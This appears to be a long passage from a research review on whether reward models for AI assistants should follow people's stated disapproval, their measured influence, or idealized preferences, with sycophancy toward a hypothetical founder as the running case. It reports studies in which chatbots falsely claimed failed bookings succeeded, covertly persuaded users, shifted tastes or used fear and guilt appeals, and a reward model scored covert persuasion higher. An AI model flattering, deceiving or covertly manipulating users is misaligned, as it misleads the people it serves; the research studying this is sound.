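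Training an AI assistant to follow people's stated disapproval could produce a new kind of sycophancy. People who say they dislike hostility may mostly dislike hostility towards themselves. If they called an assistant "biased" or "negative" whenever it disagreed with them, a rule based on those complaints would teach it to agree.

The analysis used only about 20 tweets per user, and the algorithm had picked half of them, so civil tweets from opponents may have been rare. Milli and colleagues also tried using hostility to break ties between tweets that a user had rated equally. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more tweets from their own side. A developer could likewise use a rule against flattery only to choose between answers that people like about equally.

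These statements were also closer to ratings than to general disapproval, because users judged each tweet just after reading it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) first asked young American adults about their values. Participants then had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Next, they divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a kind of low-quality news they had given at most one coin.

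Of the 38 people who reached that stage, 34 showed a gap. The definition of a gap is generous, since an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins, and people may engage with a post because they object to it. The researchers interviewed 20 of the 34 and asked them to design a news feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. Participants explained which values should guide the feed, then ranked or rejected 15 posts.

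Participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by engagement did, and contained a similar mix of political views. Participants often said balance was a goal. One placed Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader would not get only one kind of content.

This looks better than the result from Twitter, perhaps because stating a general value first made people apply it to posts they disliked. But the participants were choosing balanced news for someone else, which is easier than reading it themselves, and nobody used the feeds for a week. Four of the 20 also produced something close to the engagement-based feed. Two did so deliberately because they were thinking like a social media company, while the other two wanted trustworthy news but did not know which sources were reliable. An annotator who objects to unearned praise but knows nothing about meal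 delivery may similarly be unable to tell which praise is unearned.

### Saying the respectable thing

Kim and colleagues used fictional readers partly to reduce *social desirability bias*, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Few people want to tell a researcher that they enjoy gossip or being called brilliant, so surveys probably overstate how much people dislike flattery, by an unknown amount.

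A standard survey method could help to estimate how many people hide a taste for praise. Researchers give one group a list of four harmless statements and another group the same list plus "I like it when a chatbot praises me." People report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, about 60% of people agree with the extra statement. Researchers can then compare that figure with the share of people who agree when asked directly.

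Anonymity does not help when people are trying to impress themselves. Peeters discusses a student who envies a rival's high grade but decides to identify with his wish to congratulate the rival. Frankfurt would say the envy is no longer really the student's own, but Peeters suspects the student only wants to think of himself as a decent person. The philosopher David Velleman similarly argues that people who disown a motive may be mistaking an ideal image of themselves for who they are. The founder might like to think of herself as someone who can take harsh criticism.

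But people are sometimes sincere in wanting to be a certain kind of person. If the founder hopes to become better at taking criticism, an assistant that gave her some would help.

### Objecting to flattery but valuing a compliment

People can also sincerely condemn flattery in general but still value a particular piece of it. For TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, Becca Caddy interviewed people who enjoyed their chatbot's encouragement. One of them, Claire, found ChatGPT "sycophantic to the point of being untrustworthy" and rolled her eyes at its praise, but still got a lift from it. Luca, who felt undervalued at work, knew the chatbot was only confirming what he already thought and found this therapeutic anyway. Nadia had an exam three weeks after her father died, and said Claude had given her the right mix of grief counselling and revision.

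Claire and Luca knew what they were getting, unlike Cheng and colleagues' participants, who thought the sycophantic and critical chatbots equally objective. This matters for training because if someone likes an answer without noticing the flattery, pointing it out may change their mind, and their general objection is a good guide to what they would then say. If they have noticed the flattery and still want it, they are making an exception. Someone who objects to flattery because it usually misleads people can reasonably accept some on a bad day when they are not relying on it to decide anything.

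Everyone Caddy spoke to who had relied heavily on AI during a difficult period eventually found its validation hollow or exaggerated. Luca began to wonder whether he was being "love bombed" and toned down the chatbot's personality. Abbey had felt supported in a dispute with her manager until she pasted in a conversation and the chatbot mistakenly sided with the manager. She concluded that it would have agreed with her however badly she behaved. A journalist chose these few people for their stories, but their experience suggests that someone can knowingly enjoy flattery and still misjudge how it affects them.

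The Reddit discussions were also divided, with about 10% showing positive sentiment towards sycophancy and about 9% negative, though counting emotional words, as this analysis did, is a crude way to measure approval. A developer who wrote rules only from complaints would not hear from users whom validation had helped, for instance to recognize abuse, until the behaviour was gone. This happened with some of GPT-4o's supporters.

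### Where stated disapproval is reliable

Stated disapproval is most reliable for behaviour that works only while people are unaware of it. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot learned to claim that failed travel bookings had succeeded. A user might rate that conversation highly, but only because they believed the claim. Someone might likewise give a high rating to an assistant that got them to sign a lease by concealing the evidence against it. People who condemn such behaviour are unlikely to make an exception when they discover it in their own conversation, so a rule against it can override good ratings with little downside.

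Stated disapproval is a less reliable guide to how warm or encouraging an assistant should be, because many people want some encouragement even when they recognise it as such. A person's own instruction is better evidence here than a survey, especially if they gave it calmly and keep it after seeing how it changes the answers.

People's objections can also be mistaken, as Huck's were, or self-serving, like those of the Twitter users who mainly removed attacks on their own side. We have to ask whether an objection rests on good reasons, which is why some philosophers look beyond what people say to what they would want if they were better informed.

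## Should a reward model follow measured influence?

People's objections can be mistaken or self-serving, so a developer might give less weight to what they say and more to how answers affect them. A developer who thinks behaviour reveals what people truly want would then reward the answers that move them, while one who worries about manipulation would penalize each answer according to how far it moves people.

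### The case for trusting behaviour

The argument for rewarding what moves people is mainly that doing otherwise is paternalistic. Saying that she hates flattery takes the founder no effort, but she spends her own evenings with the assistant that praises her. If she keeps coming back and the developer replaces the praise with criticism, it is overruling her about her own life. The developer isn't neutral either, since people tend to see whatever they approve of in someone as that person's true self.

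*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this argument is hard to dismiss. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it is holding an adult to a rule she may have had good reasons to withdraw.

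The argument works even if people aren't perfectly rational, as long as they judge their own interests better than a company would, which they usually do. But it also assumes that the behaviour a company measures is something the person decided to do, and people often spend time on an app without deciding to.

### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes someone will move the bowl out of reach.

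Their model gives each user two decision-makers. The impulsive one, system 1, goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The forward-looking one, system 2, can decide to leave only when system 1 has lost interest. The model was built for feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits an assistant whose replies end with tempting questions. It needs four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a reply to system 2 while the founder still wants to be there.
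- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each reply, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a reply hooks system 1, so that she carries on without deciding to.

A session has two phases. At first she wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) replies on average, and each one leaves her better off by v − W. Then she has had enough, but she stays for as long as the replies keep hooking her. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) replies on average, and each one costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

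average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her average welfare would be negative, she foresees this through system 2 and doesn't open the app. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, and the company makes its replies steadily more tempting.

| Chance that a reply hooks her (p) | Average session | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 replies | 2.5 |
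| 0.5 | 6 replies | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 replies | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | None, because she has quit | 0 |

A company that tracked session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that makes sessions longest leaves the user with zero welfare, the same as if the app did not exist. In their model, this happens even though the company only wants to make users happy, because it wrongly assumes that longer sessions mean happier users.

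Better answers could lengthen sessions too. If no reply ever hooked the founder but q rose from 0.8 to 0.833, her sessions would also last six replies, and her welfare would rise to 3. The company can't tell from session length which change it has made, just as a choice rate doesn't distinguish attraction from endorsement.

Tempting replies can be good for her if they are also more valuable. If v is 1.5 + 0.8p, for example, her welfare rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.86. Session length keeps growing well after her welfare has started to fall.

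An opponent of paternalism can reply that Kleinberg and colleagues assume what they need to prove by treating system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. The founder's late-night chatting arguably reflects her preferences as much as her regret the next morning does. The model doesn't refute that view, but it does show that if she is divided in this way and sides with system 2, time spent is the wrong behaviour to count. Her decisions to open the app, pay for it or cancel would be better evidence, since system 2 makes them. But even these are weak evidence that the app is good for her, because she will keep opening one that is only slightly better than nothing.

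### The cost of correcting an algorithm

People who dislike what an algorithm gives them may be able to teach it to do better by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes. In the model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and her system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm is designed to prolong engagement, and it can offer either tempting content or content that she values more. It learns what kind of user she is from what she engages with. If she always accepts the tempting content, it gains nothing by offering anything else. To change that, she has to turn some of it down and give up whatever she would have got from it.

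Suppose the founder values a critical answer at 10 and a flattering one at 8, and enough other users like flattery that the algorithm offers it by default. Refusing the flattery is worthwhile only if the number of interactions she looks ahead is greater than:

value of criticism / (value of criticism − value of flattery) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If she valued flattery at 9, refusing it would be her best strategy only if she looked more than 10 interactions ahead. Otherwise, she would do best to accept it every time, and her record would look like that of someone who prefers flattery.

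A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it took a little effort. If flattery holds her attention twice as long as criticism does, and pressing the button takes her 1 unit of effort, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, which is doubtful for flattery. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating its users, even when this delays their progress. Someone who believes the validation is helping has no reason to press the button. The founder wouldn't press it either if she took the praise for a fair assessment.

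### Measuring influence in order to limit it

The opposite proposal treats a change in the person as a possible warning sign. To calculate an answer's measured influence, researchers compare two groups of people:

influence = average outcome after the answer − average outcome after the reference answer

Researchers assign the answers to two groups at random, so that on average the groups differ only in what they read. The outcome they measure can be a belief, a choice or a return visit. During training, the developer could then subtract from each answer's reward a penalty proportional to the size of its influence in either direction.

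In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. When trained for long-term engagement, it pushed users' tastes towards a narrow region where it could engage them more. The researchers then also rewarded it for choosing items that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if it had picked items at random. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the score for matching users' original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that their method also penalizes harmless changes.

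Among real people, influence varies greatly with the setting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change strangers' minds about British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

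The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. When the researchers limited one system to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. When they contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so an answer's measured influence depends on when they measure it.

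Covert persuasion in everyday use had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, those participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

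The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. Yet people whose earlier chats had suggested more openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though they received more than twice as many persuasive conversations. Passing remarks may be weak arguments. Flattery has more openings, because an assistant can praise the user in almost any conversation about the user's own work.

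Measuring small effects also takes many participants. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, an experiment needs about 1,600 people per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting an influence of 0.1 standard deviations. No developer could do that for every answer. Developers would have to measure broad types of answer or train a model to predict influence, and an assistant might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

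### Influence that ratings miss

The reason to measure an assistant's influence is that people's ratings may not reveal it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to judge eight kinds of misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each judgement, the participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. It tried to change their judgement in four of the conversations and chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs, in the other four.

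The chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above the midpoint of a nine-point immorality scale, and for strictness when they had rated it below the midpoint. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 of them) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
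| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing, so feedback on those qualities would have given a developer little sign that one chatbot was changing people's moral judgements.

The study is small, though, and finding no difference between ratings doesn't show that they were equal. Participants were also comparing an argument about misconduct with small talk about pets, so similar ratings don't show that they failed to notice the persuasion. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that ruled this out as the explanation. The neutral conversations are a weak check on it, because their average rating was already near the middle.

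In the much larger trial by Velez and colleagues, a developer who asked people only about trust would have missed the covert persuasion. People with the covert chatbot trusted it about as much as the control group trusted theirs, but they thought it slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11).

The researchers also used a public reward model to score covertly and openly persuasive replies to the same 437 messages. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. This suggests that, when an assistant has a hidden aim, training on such scores could favour persuasion that is harder to notice. It doesn't show that the reward model favours persuasion over a neutral answer, because both kinds of reply were meant to persuade.

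### When evidence and flattery have the same influence

Even a perfect measurement of influence would not show whether the influence was good. Suppose a researcher asks three large groups of founders with similar plans how likely their companies are to survive three years. The first group reads a neutral summary of their plans and says 50% on average. The second reads an answer with genuine records showing that customers of similar companies stay for more than two years, and says 60%. The third reads that their plans are original and thorough, and also says 60%.

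The evidence and the flattery each have an influence of 10 points. If the developer subtracts 0.02 from the reward for every point of influence, both answers lose 0.2, so a flattering answer that was 0.25 ahead of the evidence stays 0.25 ahead. Only the neutral summary, which told the founders nothing new, gains on the others.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against the theory. Arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. A penalty on influence would therefore have treated the chatbot almost identically whichever side it argued, even though a fact-check across the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories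 false.

Ratings would have done worse, because participants thought the misleading chatbot had the stronger arguments (4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale) and found it more collaborative. But when the researchers pooled all four of their experiments and counted only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, people rated the debunking chatbot 0.23 standard deviations higher.

Penalising influence could even make an assistant more sycophantic. Suppose the founder is 70% sure that her company will survive. Flattery would leave her at 70%, and fair criticism would bring her down to 40%. If influence is measured against giving her no answer, flattery has none and criticism has 30 points, so the penalty applies only to the criticism. If influence is measured against fair criticism, the penalty applies to the flattery instead, but then the developer must already know what fair criticism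 would be.

The choice of reference has complicated real measurements too. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro with that of reading information cards, among 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model looked least influential on health, where it tried to steer people's choice between two food supplements, but the health cards were themselves unusually persuasive. The researchers had presented them as reviews from a focus group.

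They also found that, in conversations about public policy, the model was not detectably better at changing beliefs when they told it to manipulate people than when they gave it only a side to argue for. Yet it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% otherwise. A developer who wants to prevent manipulation therefore has to look at how an answer persuades people as well as how much it changes them.

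### What would make influence acceptable?

Accuracy is the obvious further standard, since the retention records are true and relevant. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction, and debunked them about as well as it had without it. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

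When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, partly by selecting true but misleading facts. An assistant could similarly mislead the founder by listing only the meal-delivery companies that survived. Checking each claim would not catch this or vague praise like "original and thorough". The person receiving the answer isn't a reliable check either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

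Consent looks more promising for the founder, because she asked for criticism and so agreed to let it change her mind. But people can't foresee everything they are agreeing to, and the influence itself may produce their later approval. Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice with an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt and is satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

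In their simplest example, a user called Bob would give an assistant −100 for starting to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Once converted, he would give it +100 each time it fed him more conspiracy theories. If it has more than two turns, an assistant that maximizes his total rating will convert him. An assistant that followed only his initial preferences would not, but if he already believed the theories at the start, it would feed them to him indefinitely. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many situations the assistant should do nothing.

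A third standard is whether the effect survives disclosure. The developer would tell people how an answer was meant to influence them, then measure their beliefs again. People should still be convinced if the answer relied on good evidence rather than a trick. Costello and colleagues' results are encouraging. After the misleading conversations in their first experiment, participants learned of the deception in a second chat, which also rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, the effect of a debunking conversation remained intact after corrections.

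However, those corrections supplied counterarguments as well as disclosure. People who only read a warning that their chatbot might be sycophantic stayed about as sure that they were right, so flattery might pass this test. Good evidence could also fail it, since Orchinik and Rand's warning about AI persuasion roughly halved attitude change but contained nothing to help people tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

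Measured influence is more useful for deciding which ratings to check. If founders rate a type of answer highly and become much more confident after reading it, a developer could have someone who knows the meal-delivery business read those answers before training on the ratings. The expert would approve the retention records and reject the empty praise, even though each moved people by 10 points. The expert has to judge whether the founder would still be more confident if she knew what the expert knows.

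## Should a reward model follow idealized preferences?

An expert who asks whether the founder would still be confident if she knew more is estimating an idealized preference. A developer could train a reward model on such estimates, so that it scored an answer by how much the reader would favour it under better conditions, regardless of which answer she clicked. Philosophers and economists have described these conditions in several ways, and not all of them clearly favour the critical answer, even though the founder presumably doesn't want to lose her savings over a figure she never checked.

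### What the founder would want if she knew more

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. People's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

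Harsanyi wants to correct people's mistakes without overruling their values. Under the principle of "preference autonomy", only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good for that person. On this view, something the founder wants is bad for her only if it conflicts with something she wants at a deeper level. A developer who withholds flattery from her therefore has to point to another of the founder's own aims, such as building a company that lasts, and can't just appeal to the view that flattery is undignified.

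But the definition, read literally, can favour the wrong answer. A founder with all the relevant facts would already know how long meal-delivery customers stay, so the critical answer would tell her nothing new and she might prefer the praise.

Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by turning the informed person into an adviser. He imagines giving a person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. A+ has no use for more information, but he may still want A to have it. The founder's informed self would therefore want her to hear about the retention figure.

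Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse, so he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. The founder's adviser would also know how she reacts to bluntness. If a harsh reply would make her close the chat and launch anyway, the adviser would probably want her to get a warmer reply that still mentioned the figure. If someone were about to abandon a sound plan out of nerves, their adviser might even want them to hear some praise that the plan didn't quite deserve.

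Suppose the founder has no evidence that her customers will stay for two years, but they would. An adviser with full information might want her to hear that the plan was excellent, and a reward model trained on that advice would learn to score lucky guesses highly. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare uses the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's distinction between the right action, which is best given all the facts, and the rational action, which was most likely to be right even if it turns out badly. Developers want rational answers, so they should idealize the founder's knowledge only up to what an assistant could have found out when it replied.

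In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests the desire itself. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and a desire is rational if it survives. Brandt called this process *cognitive psychotherapy* and intended it to be free of value judgements, so nobody tells the person what to want. He expected some desires to fade, including exaggerated ones left over from early deprivation. If the founder craves praise because she got little as a child, the craving might weaken after she repeatedly reminds herself that people now respect her.

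The founder's liking for praise also might not weaken. On Brandt's test, a desire that survives is rational whatever its object, even if it survives only because it is stubborn. Sennett concludes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the account is unworkable as it stands. If her liking for praise did survive, the test would give her no reason to disown it, though it would still undermine her wish to launch a company on a false assumption. An assistant could act on both results by complimenting her and then showing her the retention records.

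### From one person's good to everyone's values

The philosopher David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, relies on imagination where Harsanyi relies on information. Lewis holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that valuing something means desiring to desire it, and that the ideal conditions involve imaginative acquaintance with it. The founder would have to fully imagine being someone whom praise sustains and being someone who hears about problems early, and then find out which desires she would want to have.

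She might well want to have both. As Nolan notes, Lewis declined to say how to balance one value against another, so a developer could learn from this exercise that encouragement and accuracy both matter and still not know which answer should score higher. It is also uncertain whose dispositions count, since "we" could mean nearly everyone or, at the narrowest, only the speaker.

Lewis admits that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had had different dispositions. This matters more when the thing being evaluated can change people's dispositions. If people grew up with flattering assistants and came to want to enjoy praise, a developer who consulted their dispositions would find that flattery was valuable, even though flattery had helped shape those dispositions.

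*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends idealization to the whole of humanity. The essay starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. If the founder wants a business that survives, her request for a launch date is roughly like Fred's request for box A.

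Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". The third condition goes beyond Harsanyi's because it includes people's wishes about their own character. If the founder wishes she could take criticism calmly, the extrapolation is based on what she would want if she could.

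An AI system following this standard would act only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. Under this rule, a developer might forbid praise that misleads people about their savings, since few would defend it on reflection, but let each user choose how warm the answers are.

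Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition for a future superintelligence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as suitable only for an extremely advanced system, and only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align such a system with complicated targets. The proposal was not meant for scoring replies to a business plan, but it makes explicit some choices that the other theories leave open.

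| Account | What it idealizes | Who judges | What it suggests for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Her information, reasoning and state of mind | The founder, informed and calm | The critical answer, unless she already knows what it would tell her |
| Brandt | How often and how vividly she thinks about the facts | Nobody; her desires survive or fade | Accurate content, plus praise if her liking for it survives |
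| Railton | Her knowledge, imagination and reasoning about means | Her informed self, advising her actual self | The retention figure, in whatever tone she would take in |
| Lewis | Her acquaintance with what each option is like | "We", who may be everyone or only her | Both accuracy and encouragement may count, with no rule for trading them off |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone's knowledge, thinking and character | Humanity, where its extrapolated wishes agree | No misleading praise, and her own choice of tone |

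The accounts also differ over people who would want something nasty even if they knew everything. Suppose a man has quarrelled with a friend and wants help writing a message to humiliate the friend, and would still want it after hearing the friend's side. Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, such as malice and envy, from what society should promote, even if they are a person's true preferences. Railton accepts that cruelty might be part of what is good for some people, but would object to it on moral grounds. Either way, the assistant shouldn't write the message, but the reason is concern for the friend, not the man's idealized preferences.

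### Does more information lead to one verdict?

All these accounts assume that a person who understood the facts better would arrive at a definite preference. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman argues that this need not happen, because the same facts can move a person differently depending on how that person represents them. The founder could read that nine in ten companies like hers close within three years, or watch an interview with the owner of one that survived. Both could be accurate and vivid. Even if she gets both, she may respond differently if the interview comes last. A developer could choose the presentation that leads to the wisest desires, but would need to know in advance which desires are wise.

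This objection is more serious for some of her preferences than for others. If the plan needs customers to stay for two years and they stay for one, she will learn that it loses money whether she reads a sentence, sees a chart or talks to a bankrupt competitor. But how much risk she wants to take could easily depend on which of these she gets. A developer could therefore check whether a preference holds across several fair presentations, and treat it as unsettled if it doesn't. Yudkowsky has a similar idea, and uses the word *spread* for unpredictability in an extrapolated wish. When there is too much spread, the AI system should leave the question open rather than guess.

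David Sobel raises a different problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what each is like to live, but some lives depend on not knowing about others. Someone who remembers years in a modern city can't experience the life of a person who has known only a closed religious community. If they lived one life after another, memories of the earlier ones would change their experience of the later ones. Erasing the memories of each life before the next and restoring them all at the end would avoid that, but there is little reason to trust the judgement of someone who has just recovered the memories of several lifetimes.

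Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that people appreciate a life partly through their own character and concerns, which differ from one possible life to another. A founder who has spent ten years building a company may prize independence in a way she would not have learned to if she had kept her job. An adviser who remembered both careers and could appreciate each might not speak for either version of her, and might be so unlike the founder that the founder would have no reason to accept the advice.

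Railton anticipated some of this. In one footnote, he concedes that giving people the information and abilities they lack may disturb the very interests the exercise is meant to reveal, much as asking about preferences can change them. In another, he suggests that a large change in belief could be reached through many limited ones. We have a fairly good idea how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned about milk, and could extend such judgements step by step. This works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result. Railton calls that condition "a big 'if'", and Velleman's argument gives a reason to doubt it.

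These objections limit how far a reward model can idealize preferences. Working out whether the founder would want to know about the retention records takes one or two steps, but working out whether she should be an entrepreneur at all requires comparing two lives. A developer who trained an assistant to answer that second question for her would be relying on a judgement that perhaps nobody could make.

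### Is there a rational person underneath?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize economists who try to work out what people would choose without their psychological errors. Those economists model each person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology provides no evidence for such an agent.

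One of their examples is someone in a cafeteria who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. A person with perfect reasoning and complete self-control could also fancy whichever food they saw first. This person makes no mistake of fact or logic, so removing such mistakes would not reveal a true preference that the layout had interfered with.

The founder may be like this about tone. She might enjoy gentle criticism on a tired evening and blunt criticism the next morning, without being mistaken either time. Ghafouri and colleagues' discussion of constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, supports this possibility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values may have no common scale.

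The founder's mistake about retention is different because it is a belief about her customers that the evidence does not support. A developer can correct it without assuming that she has a hidden, fully rational self.

That suggests a more modest proposal of correcting only errors a developer can name. The developer asks which answer the founder would prefer if she knew the retention records and realized the praise was not based on them. The developer leaves everything else about her as it is, including her liking for compliments. If she would still pick the flattering answer, the idealized label matches her click.

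Yudkowsky measures the *distance* of an extrapolation from a person's current preferences by how hard the result would be to explain to them. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. He argues that human helpers should stay at the short end, because people predict one another badly and are too keen to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should not override them. A developer could adopt the same limit and use a correction only if most people accepted it when they heard the reasons.

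Partial correction can make a decision worse, though, if the error it removes had been cancelling out another. Suppose it costs the founder $240 to win a customer. She expects each one to bring in $10 a month for 24 months, so she thinks the plan just breaks even. In fact customers stay for 12 months but bring in $25 a month, or $300 altogether, so the company is viable. If the assistant corrects only the retention figure, she will expect $120 from each customer and give up.

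Calling something an error also requires a standard. Few people would dispute that a wrong retention figure is a mistake, but they agree much less about whether someone enjoys praise too much. A developer who included that in a list of errors would again be deciding what sort of person someone else ought to be.

### Who predicts the idealized preference?

No dataset contains idealized preferences, since nobody has ever met the conditions that define them. Either an annotator has to predict them by imagining a better-informed founder, or a developer has to ask a language model to predict them. Reflective endorsement can provide some evidence, but people who reconsider an answer still lack most of the facts and may be no calmer than before.

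Harsanyi says people make such predictions by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes, education and background, and asking what they would then want. This relies on what he calls the *similarity postulate*, the assumption that people react in much the same way once the predictor has allowed for the known differences between them. Nobody can test the postulate directly, and people sometimes misapply it, as when someone who dislikes seafood uses that dislike to judge how much a keen fish eater enjoys fish. An annotator who finds compliments embarrassing could make the same mistake about the founder. Harsanyi replies that people have to make these judgements anyway, however badly, since refusing to choose which hungry relative gets the food would leave everyone hungry. Developers are in a similar position, because a reward model will give the two answers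 some score.

The predictions may not have to be very accurate. Suppose that, after seeing the retention records, 80% of founders would prefer the critical answer and 20% the flattering one. A predictor labels the second group correctly but misses some of the first, labelling them as people who would prefer flattery. The labels would then favour flattery in this share of cases:

20% + (80% × share missed)

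If the predictor misses a quarter of the first group, the labels favour flattery 40% of the time. If the assistant starts by flattering in 20% of answers and β is 0.1, as before, training would reduce flattery to less than 1% of answers. If the predictor misses 45% of the group, the labels favour flattery 56% of the time, and training would raise it to about 74% of answers. Training increases flattery once the predictor misses more than three in eight.

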